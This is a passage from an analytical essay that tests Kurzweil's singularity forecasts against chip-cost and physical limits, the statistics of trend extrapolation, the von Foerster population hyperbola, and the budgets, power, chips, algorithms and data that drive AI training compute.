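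On balance, the cost per transistor fell slowly until about 2018, then levelled off, and is now rising for large AI chips. Further gains in price-performance will have to come mostly from better use of transistors or from lower profit margins.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it took to keep transistor density doubling. They divided research spending at Intel and dozens of other chip and equipment companies by the wages of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers the money could have employed. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while density kept growing at about 35 percent a year, so each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in the early 1970s.

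The measure is rough because it treats money spent on laboratory machines as if it paid for people, and because some of the research had goals other than density. But the decline would still be large even if the measure were off by a factor of two or three.

Density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or 21.5 times, so each doubling took about 14 percent more research than the one before. Judging by these figures, if the number of researchers stopped growing, each doubling would take about 14 percent longer than the last: 2 years, then 2.3, 2.6, 3.0 and so on. Seven doublings would take about 22 years instead of 14. Density would keep rising indefinitely, but no longer exponentially.

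The industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the growth rate steady. It has kept spending since 2014, yet density growth has slowed sharply, which suggests that research productivity is falling faster than before. In *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, a round-up of the industry's main research conference, Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write that "massive research efforts yield small incremental gains" while improvements in density, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl". AI systems might supply the extra research effort without extra people, but they would still have to wait for factories and test wafers.

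### Atoms and heat

Neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal are 0.235 nanometres apart. The wires planned for the A3 generation repeat every 12 to 16 nanometres, so each wire will be about 30 atoms wide. At that width, electrons scatter off the sides and the resistance rises steeply. The silicon channels in today's best transistors are already only about 5 nanometres thick. When a gate gets much shorter than 10 nanometres, electrons start to tunnel past it, and the transistor no longer switches off properly. Two-dimensional shrinking therefore has perhaps a factor of ten left in principle, and imec plans to use only part of that by 2038.

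Heat sets another limit. In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Adding two 8-bit numbers takes 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules in the measurements that Hennessy cites, over a million times the minimum for erasing eight bits.

Conventional chips can't close most of that gap. A transistor has to hold its state reliably against thermal noise, a single multiplication switches many transistors, and each switch has to charge the wires attached to it. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the energy used by switching, wiring and leakage in CMOS, the standard chip technology, which uses paired transistors. Its central estimate for the best possible CMOS chip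 is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. If efficiency doubles every two years from 2023, chips will reach that limit around 2038.

A brain's worth of computing fits easily within this limit. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough to match the brain. An ideal chip running at that speed would draw a fifth of a watt, compared with the brain's 20 watts.

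Kurzweil's original singularity would need too much energy. He expected the world to add 10³⁵ operations per second of computing capacity in a single year of the mid-2040s. Even ideal conventional chips would need 2 × 10¹⁹ watts to run that capacity, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If each operation erased just one bit at Landauer's minimum, the power needed would still be over ten times humanity's present energy use. His newer goal, a millionfold expansion of one person's intelligence, needs about 10²⁰ operations per second. On ideal conventional chips, that would take 21 kilowatts per person, around eight times the average person's total energy use today.

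### Which successors already work?

Three-dimensional circuits, which Kurzweil expected to take over when Moore's law ended, are the furthest along of the possible successors. Stacked memory is standard in AI chips. Huawei has made a phone processor with blocks of logic arranged in layers, a technique it calls logic folding, and reports a 53.5 percent gain in density. Stacked transistors work only as test devices. Heat limits all of these designs because each new layer produces more heat and makes the layers below harder to cool.

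Channels made of materials a few atoms thick could let engineers shorten the gate further without the leakage. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that imec, TSMC and the toolmaker ASML made both types of transistor with such channels on a full-size wafer, and that 94 percent of the devices worked. Nobody has built a commercial processor from them.

Light already carries data between chips. TSMC planned to start producing packages with built-in optical links in 2026, and claims they are twice as power-efficient as links that plug into the circuit board. The savings matter because fetching data from a separate memory chip takes tens of thousands of times as much energy as adding two 8-bit numbers. Computing with light is less advanced. In 2025 the company Lightmatter described an optical processor that ran standard neural networks at 65.5 trillion operations per second on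 about 80 watts. Nvidia's H100, an electronic chip from 2022, does about 1,000 trillion comparable operations per second on 700 watts, so it does more operations per joule.

Reversible computing is the only candidate for getting below Landauer's minimum. The minimum applies only to erasing information, so a machine that can run every step backwards is not bound by it and can recover most of the energy it puts into its circuits. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported a test chip that recovered some of the energy in simple circuits. No reversible processor yet competes with an ordinary one, and the method saves the most energy when the circuits switch slowly, so it needs more hardware for the same speed.

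TSMC now takes five to seven years to develop even a familiar kind of transistor and bring it to high-volume production. If stacked transistors reach the market in 2036, they will have taken 12 years from imec's working device of 2024. On that schedule, a reversible processor would have to work in the laboratory by about 2033 to be on sale in 2045.

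## How far ahead can an exponential trend be trusted?

Engineers can partly predict the next few generations of chips, but anyone forecasting 2045 has to rely on the trend itself. Researchers have tested how well this kind of extrapolation works on dozens of other technologies. Forecasts up to 20 years ahead have done fairly well, but with wide margins of error. There is little evidence about longer forecasts, and a famous one that named an exact day failed in November 2026.

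### Time or production?

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. It tested six forecasting rules by hindcasting, which means fitting each rule to the data before a chosen past year and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

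Two of the rules, a general form of Moore's law and Wright's law, did best or nearly best. Under the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which dates from a 1936 study of aeroplane manufacturing, cost falls by a fixed percentage every time cumulative production (the number of units ever made) doubles. The two rules imply different causes, since cost falls with the passage of time under Moore's law but only with further production under Wright's.

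Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between rules were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. A rule that combined the two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and his colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

The near-tie has a simple explanation, which they credit to an earlier researcher, Devendra Sahal. Suppose cost falls exponentially, c = c₀e^(−at), and cumulative production grows exponentially, x = x₀e^(gt). Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

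c = c₀(x/x₀)^(−a/g),

which is Wright's law. If cost halves every two years and cumulative production doubles every year, each doubling of production cuts cost by 29 percent, and both rules forecast the same price. Production did grow roughly exponentially for almost all of the 62 technologies. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one rule misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount.

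The two rules give different forecasts once production stops growing exponentially. If factories in the example make the same number of units every year for the next ten years, cumulative production grows only sixfold. Wright's law then predicts that cost will fall by a factor of 2.4, while Moore's rule predicts a factor of 32. Data from years of exponential growth cannot show which is right, and for chips the number of researchers was rising at the same time. Anyone who extends the trend in computing prices to mid-century is therefore assuming either that production will keep growing exponentially or that the trend doesn't depend on it.

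### How fast the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a Moore-style forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock with standard deviation K, the technology's yearly volatility. Shocks in this model are permanent, so if a lucky year makes a product unusually cheap, the next year starts from the lower price. Forecasters more often draw a straight line through all the data and assume that prices return to it, which makes distant forecasts look more reliable than they are.

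To forecast τ years ahead, one adds μτ to today's value of y. This can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate over the τ years and contribute a variance of K²τ. The forecaster also has only an estimate of μ, based on m yearly changes, and that estimate has a variance of K²/m. An error in the slope grows with every year of the forecast, so it contributes K²τ²/m. The variance of the whole forecast is

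K²(τ + τ²/m).

The two terms are equal when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point, uncertainty about the slope is the larger term.

For transistors, Farmer and Lafond report 38 years of prices, or 37 yearly changes, with μ = −0.50 and K = 0.24. The price fell by 39 percent in a typical year. Extending this trend for 20 years gives a fall of e¹⁰, or 22,000-fold. The variance is 0.24² × (20 + 400/37) = 1.77, so the standard deviation is 1.33. A 95 percent range is about two standard deviations either way, a factor of 14, so the price could fall anywhere from 1,600-fold to 300,000-fold.

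That range is still too narrow. In the hindcasts, squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. The table includes Farmer and Lafond's correction for this.

| Years ahead | Expected fall in transistor price | 95% margin, simple formula | 95% margin, corrected | Corrected margin in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150-fold | factor of 5 | factor of 10 | ±4.5 |
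| 20 | 22,000-fold | factor of 14 | factor of 35 | ±7 |
| 40 | 490 million-fold | factor of 73 | factor of 350 | ±12 |

The margin also depends on the choice of series. Prices of DRAM, the main memory in computers, had a volatility of 0.38, which would widen the simple 20-year margin from a factor of 14 to about 60.

As with errors about the brain's computing power, a large error in price moves the date by only a few years. But the 40-year row, the span from Kurzweil's 2005 book to 2045, goes well beyond the evidence, because Farmer and Lafond's main tests stopped at 20 years. They also found signs that progress falls short of the forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although they had less data there.

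Their sample also favored the method. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. A forecaster in the 1960s would not have known to leave nuclear electricity out.

In Khan and Mann's data, transistor prices fell more than fivefold in one seven-year period but only halved in the next, so someone who extended the first trend would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.6. With seven years of data and a volatility of 0.24, the formula gives a standard deviation of a factor of 2.5. By this measure, the slowdown that many engineers call the end of Moore's law is an ordinary forecast error. The formula's margins of error are therefore realistic, but they can't be used to distinguish a temporary slowdown from the end of a trend.

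The margins of error are still narrow enough to count against Kurzweil's original threshold, which requires $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations per second in 2045. Starting from the prices of late 2025, the natural logarithm of computing power per dollar would have to rise by 27, while Epoch AI's growth rate of 49 percent a year gives a rise of 8. If AI chips are as volatile as transistors were, and we count only three years of data behind the 49 percent, the shortfall of 19 is more than four standard deviations, even after doubling the variance.

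### Where is the ceiling?

The random walk has no ceiling, but most growth does. The standard model is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/C),

where C is the ceiling. When A is 1 percent of C, the bracket equals 0.99 and growth is almost exactly exponential. When A reaches half of C, the percentage growth rate has halved, and from there it falls towards zero.

The table shows why early data do not help find the ceiling. All three quantities start at 1 and double every two years at first.

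| Year | Exponential | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 | S-curve with a ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 16 | 256 | 204 | 256 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

Two growth curves with ceilings a thousandfold apart differ by 3 percent after ten years. Transistor prices strayed from their trend by about 24 percent in a typical year, enough to hide that difference. By year 16 the gap is 20 percent, still smaller than a typical year's deviation, and the lower curve has little more than two doublings left before it reaches its ceiling.

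The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks every exponential in nature is the early part of an S-curve. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that by the time a trend has serious effects on society, it has usually reached 7 to 13 percent of its ceiling, so at most a 14-fold increase remains. For Moore's law, he allowed less than eightfold growth from the transistor counts of 2012. The largest processors then had about 7 billion transistors, so his limit was under 60 billion. Nvidia's 2024 B200 exceeds that limit, with 104 billion transistors on each of its two chips.

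His population forecasts show the difficulty even better. An S-curve fitted to world population since the time of Christ gave him a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, around the year 2700. The uncertainty was up to 75 percent, which puts the low end at about 440 billion. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, fits another S-curve to the data since 1950 and gets 9 billion people in 2040, with growth slowing. A statistical margin covers noise around the chosen curve but not the error from choosing the wrong stretch of data.

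Kurzweil replies, as he does for Moore's law, that a new S-curve starts as the old one flattens. There is good evidence of this for chips. Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, looked at the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild and then from Intel, and found six waves of growth. In each wave, density rose about tenfold in roughly six years and then barely moved for at least three. Tenfold every nine years is a doubling every 33 months, the same rate they got by fitting a plain exponential to the years after 1973.

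Six S-curves fitted the data better than the exponential did, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. But they have 18 parameters for at most 55 yearly points, and some of the pauses may only reflect when Intel chose to release products. The fit also gives no evidence of whether a seventh wave will come. A chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential only if each wave multiplies the total by about as much as the last and arrives after about the same interval. For Kurzweil's double exponential, the multiples have to grow or the intervals have to shrink.

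Modis answers that the chain of S-curves also has a ceiling, because the small curves fit inside a larger one. The small curves get shorter as the large one nears its ceiling, so he takes ever-shorter product cycles as a sign that growth is running out, while Kurzweil takes them as a sign of acceleration. Both theories are hard to disprove, because Modis can say that a new S-curve has begun if growth passes one of his ceilings, and Kurzweil can say that the next technology is on its way if growth stalls.

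### The countdown chart

Early in his 2005 book, Kurzweil makes a much larger claim about acceleration with a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots milestones from the origin of life to the computer. His source notes, *Chart Countdown to Singularity*, define the axes as years before the present and years until the next event. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that heads towards the present.

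A trend line like this is easy to produce on a logarithmic chart. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out that doubling or halving a value hardly moves its point on such a chart. If the axis covers ten orders of magnitude, a factor of two moves the point by 3 percent of the axis's length.

The bigger problem is how people choose events. Modis's list has 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, and on average each is 2.2 times closer to the present than the one before. The gap after an event is then about 55 percent of the event's age, and this spacing gives a straight line whatever the events are. People naturally make lists like this because they remember recent things in detail and distant ones in outline. For example, an acquaintance told Modis that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet.

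Kevin Kelly objected on his blog, The Technium, that a chart of this kind will always place the singularity "just about now". Kurzweil also chose events along a single lineage, counting mammals, primates and humans as advances, but a biologist could list a similar series of branchings that leads to cows.

The blogger Kevin Drum noticed that the chart stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the month before he wrote and found that world-changing inventions should have been arriving about a week apart by then. Kurzweil gave him the same answer about logarithmic axes that he later gave Kelly.

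Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked events to fit his trend by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including Carl Sagan and the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which showed much the same slope. Modis, who had collected the lists, acknowledges that only twelve were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the data came from a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The lists show that Kurzweil did not invent the pattern, but they can't rule out a bias towards recent events, because everyone who compiled a list was looking back from the same century.

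Modis tried to turn the milestones into a forecast. He assumed they were all equally important, so a shorter gap after a milestone meant it had brought more change. An exponential fitted to these amounts of change predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. An S-curve predicted the next in 2033 and another in 2078. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) reported that none of the five milestones the exponential predicted for 2009 to 2021 had appeared.

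A year later he decided that AI was a milestone after all and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than his S-curve had predicted and 14 years later than the exponential had. After refitting the curve, he expects the next milestone in about 2050 to 2052. He reasonably doubts that anyone has forgotten a major event since the Renaissance. But by his own account, only the six milestones since then have much effect on the curve, and he chose how to date the last of them. ChatGPT produced one of the lists he used for the new version, and he corrected it. The exponential's predictions clearly failed, but six points are too few to establish the S-curve.

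The straight line on Kurzweil's chart shows hyperbolic growth, not exponential growth. The gap before the next event is always a fixed fraction of the time left before some date, so *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* describes the chart as a hyperbola with a mathematical singularity. An earlier hyperbola, based on much better data, had already given an exact date.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

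In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over two millennia. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a study of the same kind of equation applied to AI research, recall that the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The fitted equation, with t as the year, was

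N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

The decimal .87 puts the date in mid-November, and the 13th was also von Foerster's birthday.

Because the exponent is so close to 1, population doubles each time the years remaining before late 2026 fall by half. World population was roughly half a billion in 1627, with about 400 years remaining, one billion in 1827, with 200 remaining, two billion in 1927, with 100 remaining, and a little over four billion in 1977, with 50 remaining. An exponential has a constant doubling time, so it could not have fitted this record.

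When a population grows hyperbolically, its percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Economists plausibly argue that this happened because more people have more ideas, and for most of history those ideas improved farming and medicine, so more children survived and had ideas of their own. This works as long as people turn extra wealth into larger families, which they did less and less in the twentieth century. Modis thinks rising living standards gave people things they would rather do than have children.

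*Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* dates the departure from hyperbolic growth to the mid-1960s, only a few years after the forecast. The population growth rate peaked at a little over 2 percent a year and then fell, but the population took much longer to drop below the curve.

| Year | Hyperbola (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1965 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
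| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

In 1990 the world population was still slightly above the forecast, although the mechanism behind the curve had begun to fail 25 years earlier. The failure was visible much earlier in the growth rate. The formula required the rate to rise from 1.6 percent a year in 1965 to 3.7 percent in 2000, but it fell to about 1.3 percent.

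Two thousand years of data did not help predict population growth, because the cause of the growth changed within a single generation. On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people, and the population was growing by less than 1 percent a year.

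## What drives the growth of AI computing now, and how long can it last?

Most of the growth in AI computing comes from companies spending more each year, which could change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models (the total number of operations used to train them) has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It has doubled every 5.2 months and increased about 10,000-fold over the period. Chip performance per dollar has improved far more slowly, by 49 percent a year.

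### Bigger budgets, more chips and longer runs

Epoch finds that the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Higher spending and cheaper chips together account for the growth in training compute, with spending contributing about three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. The split is approximate because the figure for chips covers only the years since 2023.

The growth can also be divided by what developers do with the money. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. The number of chips in each machine grew 1.6-fold a year, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, so performance per chip must have grown at a similar rate. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the machines' performance only 2.5-fold, the remaining factor of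 two must come from longer training runs and fuller use of the machines, including lower-precision arithmetic.

Longer training runs can't add much more to the growth. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, cites outside estimates that the largest runs last three to four months. Three more doublings would stretch a run to at least two years, and its chips and methods would be out of date before it finished.

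Training compute has also been growing faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The computing used in the largest training runs can grow faster than chip production for a while because each run uses a tiny share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by January 2026 the world had AI chips equal to more than 15 million of Nvidia's H100s. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second per H100, these chips could do roughly 5 ×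 10²⁹ operations in a year, a thousand times what Grok 4 needed. If the largest run's share doubles every year, it will reach a tenth of world capacity in the early 2030s. Soon after that, training compute could not grow faster than the stock of chips.

### Why more computing makes better models

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Researchers measure its errors by the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and his colleagues found that the loss falls as a power law in computing power, data and model size, as charts reproduced by CoRecursive show. For training compute C, such a scaling law has the form

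L = L∞ + aC^(−b).

L∞ is the loss that even the best possible model would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. Kaplan's group set L∞ to zero and fitted an exponent b of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

If training compute grows fivefold a year, the loss above the floor is multiplied by 5^(−0.05) each year, a fall of about 8 percent. Each year's 8 percent is of a smaller number, so the loss should fall by less each year even as compute grows exponentially.

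Small gains in prediction can still make a large difference to what a model can do. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted test results directly to the training budget, without first predicting the loss. They found that a simple power law described the logarithm of accuracy on several popular tests and extrapolated better than earlier methods.

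After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Frontier scores on Epoch's capabilities index have risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the 22-point gap represents about a year and a half of progress. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year.

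### How fast do algorithms improve?

Better methods let developers train an equally good model with fewer operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain each year, but the 90 percent interval for the halving time is 2 to 22 months, so the yearly gain could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

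In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used a different method and also found a gain of about three times a year. They collected the prices of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming, and found that the price of achieving a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, because competition keeps those prices near cost. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about three. This is a gain in running finished models, so it supports the estimate for training only indirectly. For example, squeezing a large model's abilities into a small one makes the result cheaper to run, but doesn't make the large model cheaper to train.

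If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, rising budgets contribute about 45 percent of that growth and better algorithms about 40 percent. Cheaper chips, the trend that Moravec and Kurzweil extended, now contribute only about 15 percent.

But some of the gain from algorithms may depend on rising budgets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's group had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, and others described in the literature gave less than a further tenfold gain.

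The missing gains seemed to come from methods that help more as models grow. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers, which process many tokens at once. If the loss above the floor falls as C^(−b) for the old design and as C^(−d) for the new one, with d larger than b, then the old design needs compute proportional to C^(d/b) to match the new one at compute C. The efficiency gain therefore grows as C^(d/b − 1). In the experiments, it rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the models got better. The switch and a better balance between model size and training data together accounted for 88 percent of the gain the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

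The largest models in those experiments had about 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), thousands of times fewer than a leading model, so the gains at full scale are extrapolations. A second experiment also found slow progress at small scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. In training runs of 10¹⁹ operations, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better models raised it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

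Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the dependence on scale matters less over short periods. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations one year and 3 × 10²⁵ the next. The new methods might give a threefold gain when measured at the larger scale and a 2.5-fold gain at the smaller one. The difference gets large only when researchers credit an old invention with the benefits of many years of growing budgets. He guesses that companies measure progress over months, but they have not published the data needed to check this.

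Some estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed to match an existing model falls by a factor of up to 60 each year. One reader objected that the figure depends on models whose makers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which makes them easy to match with less compute. For frontier training, about threefold a year is a reasonable central estimate, but progress would probably be slower if training compute stopped growing.

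### The loss that started falling faster

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its own unpublished code. Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use the measure to compare progress and agree on safety limits. The loss, which OpenAI calls log-perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability (geometric mean) given to the correct token rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for that model.

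Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for the evaluator METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. Under a fixed scaling law, the decline should slow, so the law can't explain this acceleration unless effective compute suddenly grew much faster.

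The sevenfold ratio depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that time came mostly from reinforcement learning and reasoning. On METR's two lines, loss fell by about 0.07 in the first three and a quarter years and by 0.12 in the next nine months. Over the whole record it fell by about 0.05 a year, so the recent pace is three times the average.

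gw thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. By this account, the company failed for two years to train larger base models, then solved the problem in early 2026 and put two years of research into practice at once. It could then use computing capacity that had built up in the meantime. Such a jump would not repeat itself every year.

Measurement could also exaggerate the break. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it acknowledges that the test set is small. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Capability indexes show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

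In December, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve, which should help as a second company's record. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

Catching up probably explains much of the acceleration, since it began when OpenAI's long stall ended. The next few models will be a good test. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months at the recent pace and in almost three years at the old one.

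### Capital

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other long-term investments in 2025. Their plans for 2026, as Fortune listed them in October 2026, total about $740 billion, 1.8 times as much. With the 49 percent gain in price-performance, that would buy 2.7 times as much computing, close to the growth Epoch measures in chip sales.

The table projects the rise in spending forward. World output is about $123 trillion in 2026, and the calculation assumes that it grows 5 percent a year, including inflation.

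| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.74 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.4 trillion | 1.8% |
| 2030 | $7.9 trillion | 5.3% |
| 2031 | $14 trillion | 9.0% |
| 2032 | $26 trillion | 15.5% |

On this path, four companies would be investing a tenth of world output by late 2031, roughly the share the world now spends on health care. Investors would provide that much money only if AI were already earning trillions of dollars a year or clearly about to.

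The companies are already near the limit of what they can pay for out of current earnings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that investment by the same four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, further growth in investment would have to be funded by higher revenue, borrowing or new shareholders. AI developers are raising their spending even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year, and OpenAI's is growing threefold.

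The same problem arises sooner for single training runs. If the cost of a run grows 3.5-fold each year, a $1 billion run would become a $150 billion run in four years.

### Power, chips and construction

The AI computing capacity of January 2026, equivalent to 15 million H100 chips, needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. By July, Epoch estimated that AI was using tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and chips' energy efficiency doubles every two years, power use rises about 1.8-fold a year. Starting from 20 gigawatts in 2026, it would pass about 350 gigawatts, a tenth of the world's present electricity generation, in 2031.

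Electricity therefore limits growth on about the same time scale as capital. Its price is the easier part of the problem, because power is cheap compared with the equipment it runs. Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity at full capacity would cost about $770 million, so its owners could pay several times the normal price for power without greatly raising the total cost. Getting enough turbines, transformers and grid connections in time is harder.

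Chip production already limits the growth of AI computing, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Output can rise quickly when a manufacturer gets enough factory capacity. Shipments of the Google TPUs that Broadcom supplies reached about 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, up 65 percent in three months. Their combined computing power doubled to about two million H100 equivalents, because the newer chips were also faster.

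AI chips also need fast stacked memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. Memory matters most when running models, because the chip has to keep fetching the model's parameters. Epoch's index of the capacity to run AI agents, which accounts for memory and the links between chips, rose 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power rose only 2.6-fold. Better memory and links can therefore make an AI system more useful even when operations per second grow no faster, but they also give buyers a reason to compete for scarce memory.

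Construction time limits how quickly the growth of AI computing can change. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about 2.1 years to build. At 2.5-fold growth a year, chip sales rise almost sevenfold in that time, so developers have to order sites for a much larger market than today's. A change of plan in 2026 will mostly show up in 2028.

Plans for the largest sites suggest somewhat slower growth. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record holder in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had about 1.5 million H100 equivalents. Meta plans to have 3.7 million at its Hyperion site by January 2028. If no larger site opens first, the doubling time between those two records would be about eleven months.

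### Text to train on

Training works best when model size and data increase in proportion, so the data needed grows as the square root of training compute. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so training on D tokens takes about C = 0.3D² operations. If C grows fivefold a year, training needs 2.2 times as much text each year.

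In 2024 Epoch estimated that the public internet held roughly 300 trillion tokens of useful human writing, after allowing for quality and repetition. By the rule of thumb relating training data to computation, that is enough for a training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, 54 times as many as Grok 4 used. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would reach that size around the start of 2028.

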